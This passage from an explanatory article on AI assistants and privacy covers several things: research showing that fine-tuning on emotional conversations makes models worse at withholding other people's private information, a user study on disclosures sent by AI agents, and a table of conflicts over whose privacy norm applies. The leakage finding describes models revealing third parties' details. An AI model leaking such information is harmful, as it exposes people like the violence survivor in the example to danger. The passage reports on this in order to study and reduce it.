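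Goel and colleagues found two partial remedies. They used the model's internal activity to identify and remove the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed it furthest from withholding, which reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 24% to 15%. In the office experiment, replacing half of the bold replies with cautious ones reduced the drop from 98% to 65%, which is still severe.

The finding also matters for training on users' conversations. People tell chatbots about grief, illness and divorce in conversations that resemble the experiment's emotional dialogues. Fine-tuning a model on these conversations to make it more sympathetic might make it worse at protecting other users' information, even if it never repeated any of their text. The experiments used small datasets and models from 2025 or earlier, so developers would have to check whether the same thing happens in larger training runs.

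### Whose norm should the assistant follow?

Most of these tests treat each flow as having one right answer. But in Tamber and colleagues' study, two annotators who read the same message agreed only 78% of the time on whether it leaked private information. An assistant may also face a conflict between what its user wants, what the person the information is about would accept, and what most people consider appropriate.

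*Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied these individual differences with 169 participants and 61 scenarios from PrivacyLens. The researchers wrote nine versions of the message in each scenario, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. In one scenario, someone messages a friend about the new daily routine of Emily, a mutual friend who has survived violence by a partner. The least revealing version says only that a friend has a healthier routine. The most revealing one names Emily, the organisation whose meeting she attended and the fact that she jogs in the park every morning.

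Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person described, and said which versions they would be comfortable with. For some, the sender wrote the message personally. For others, an AI agent wrote and sent it automatically.

People sometimes accepted a milder version of an information flow that PrivacyLens treats as a violation. One participant, imagining that a friend's AI agent was passing on news of a recent trauma, accepted the general versions but rejected the detailed ones. An assistant can therefore often share less detail instead of withholding the information entirely, for example by saying only that someone is doing better.

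Answers also depended on the participant's role. When the message was about a third person, recipients were less concerned about identifying details than senders were. A developer who asked only recipients might therefore build an assistant that reveals too much.

Participants were more cautious about identifying details when an AI agent sent the message, and agreed less with one another. This is a problem for benchmarks that apply norms about human senders to assistants. People may accept a friend sharing certain information but be bothered when software shares it automatically, and there may not yet be a settled norm for automatic sharing.

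*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* gives priority to society's norms over individual preferences, following Nissenbaum's theory. That seems right as a default, because an assistant usually knows little about what a particular person would accept. But consent is a transmission principle, so a person's wishes can change what is appropriate, especially when the information is about them.

| Conflict | Example | A reasonable response |
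|---|---|---|
| The user is more open about himself than most people | John wants his manager to know about the recruiter, to help him get a raise | Include it, because John has asked for this and it is his own information |
| The user is more private than most people | John doesn't want colleagues to know he is on holiday | Say only that he is away |
| The user is more open about someone else than that person would be | John asks the assistant to tell a friend where Emily jogs | Leave out the place, or ask whether Emily has agreed |
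| The person described is more open than most people | Emily has written publicly about her recovery | Mention what she has published, but not her current routine |

The assistant could ask the user whenever it is unsure, but this would bring back some of the problems of consent. People get tired of answering, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which users with positive attitudes to AI failed to notice harmful disclosures in an agent's drafts. Questions are more useful if the assistant asks only about unusual or serious disclosures and names the exact detail it would share.

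The assistant also can't learn what Emily would accept by asking John, and contacting her about a message might itself reveal something. Unless she has said what she wants, the assistant has to rely on shared norms to protect her, and it should be more cautious with details that could put her in danger.
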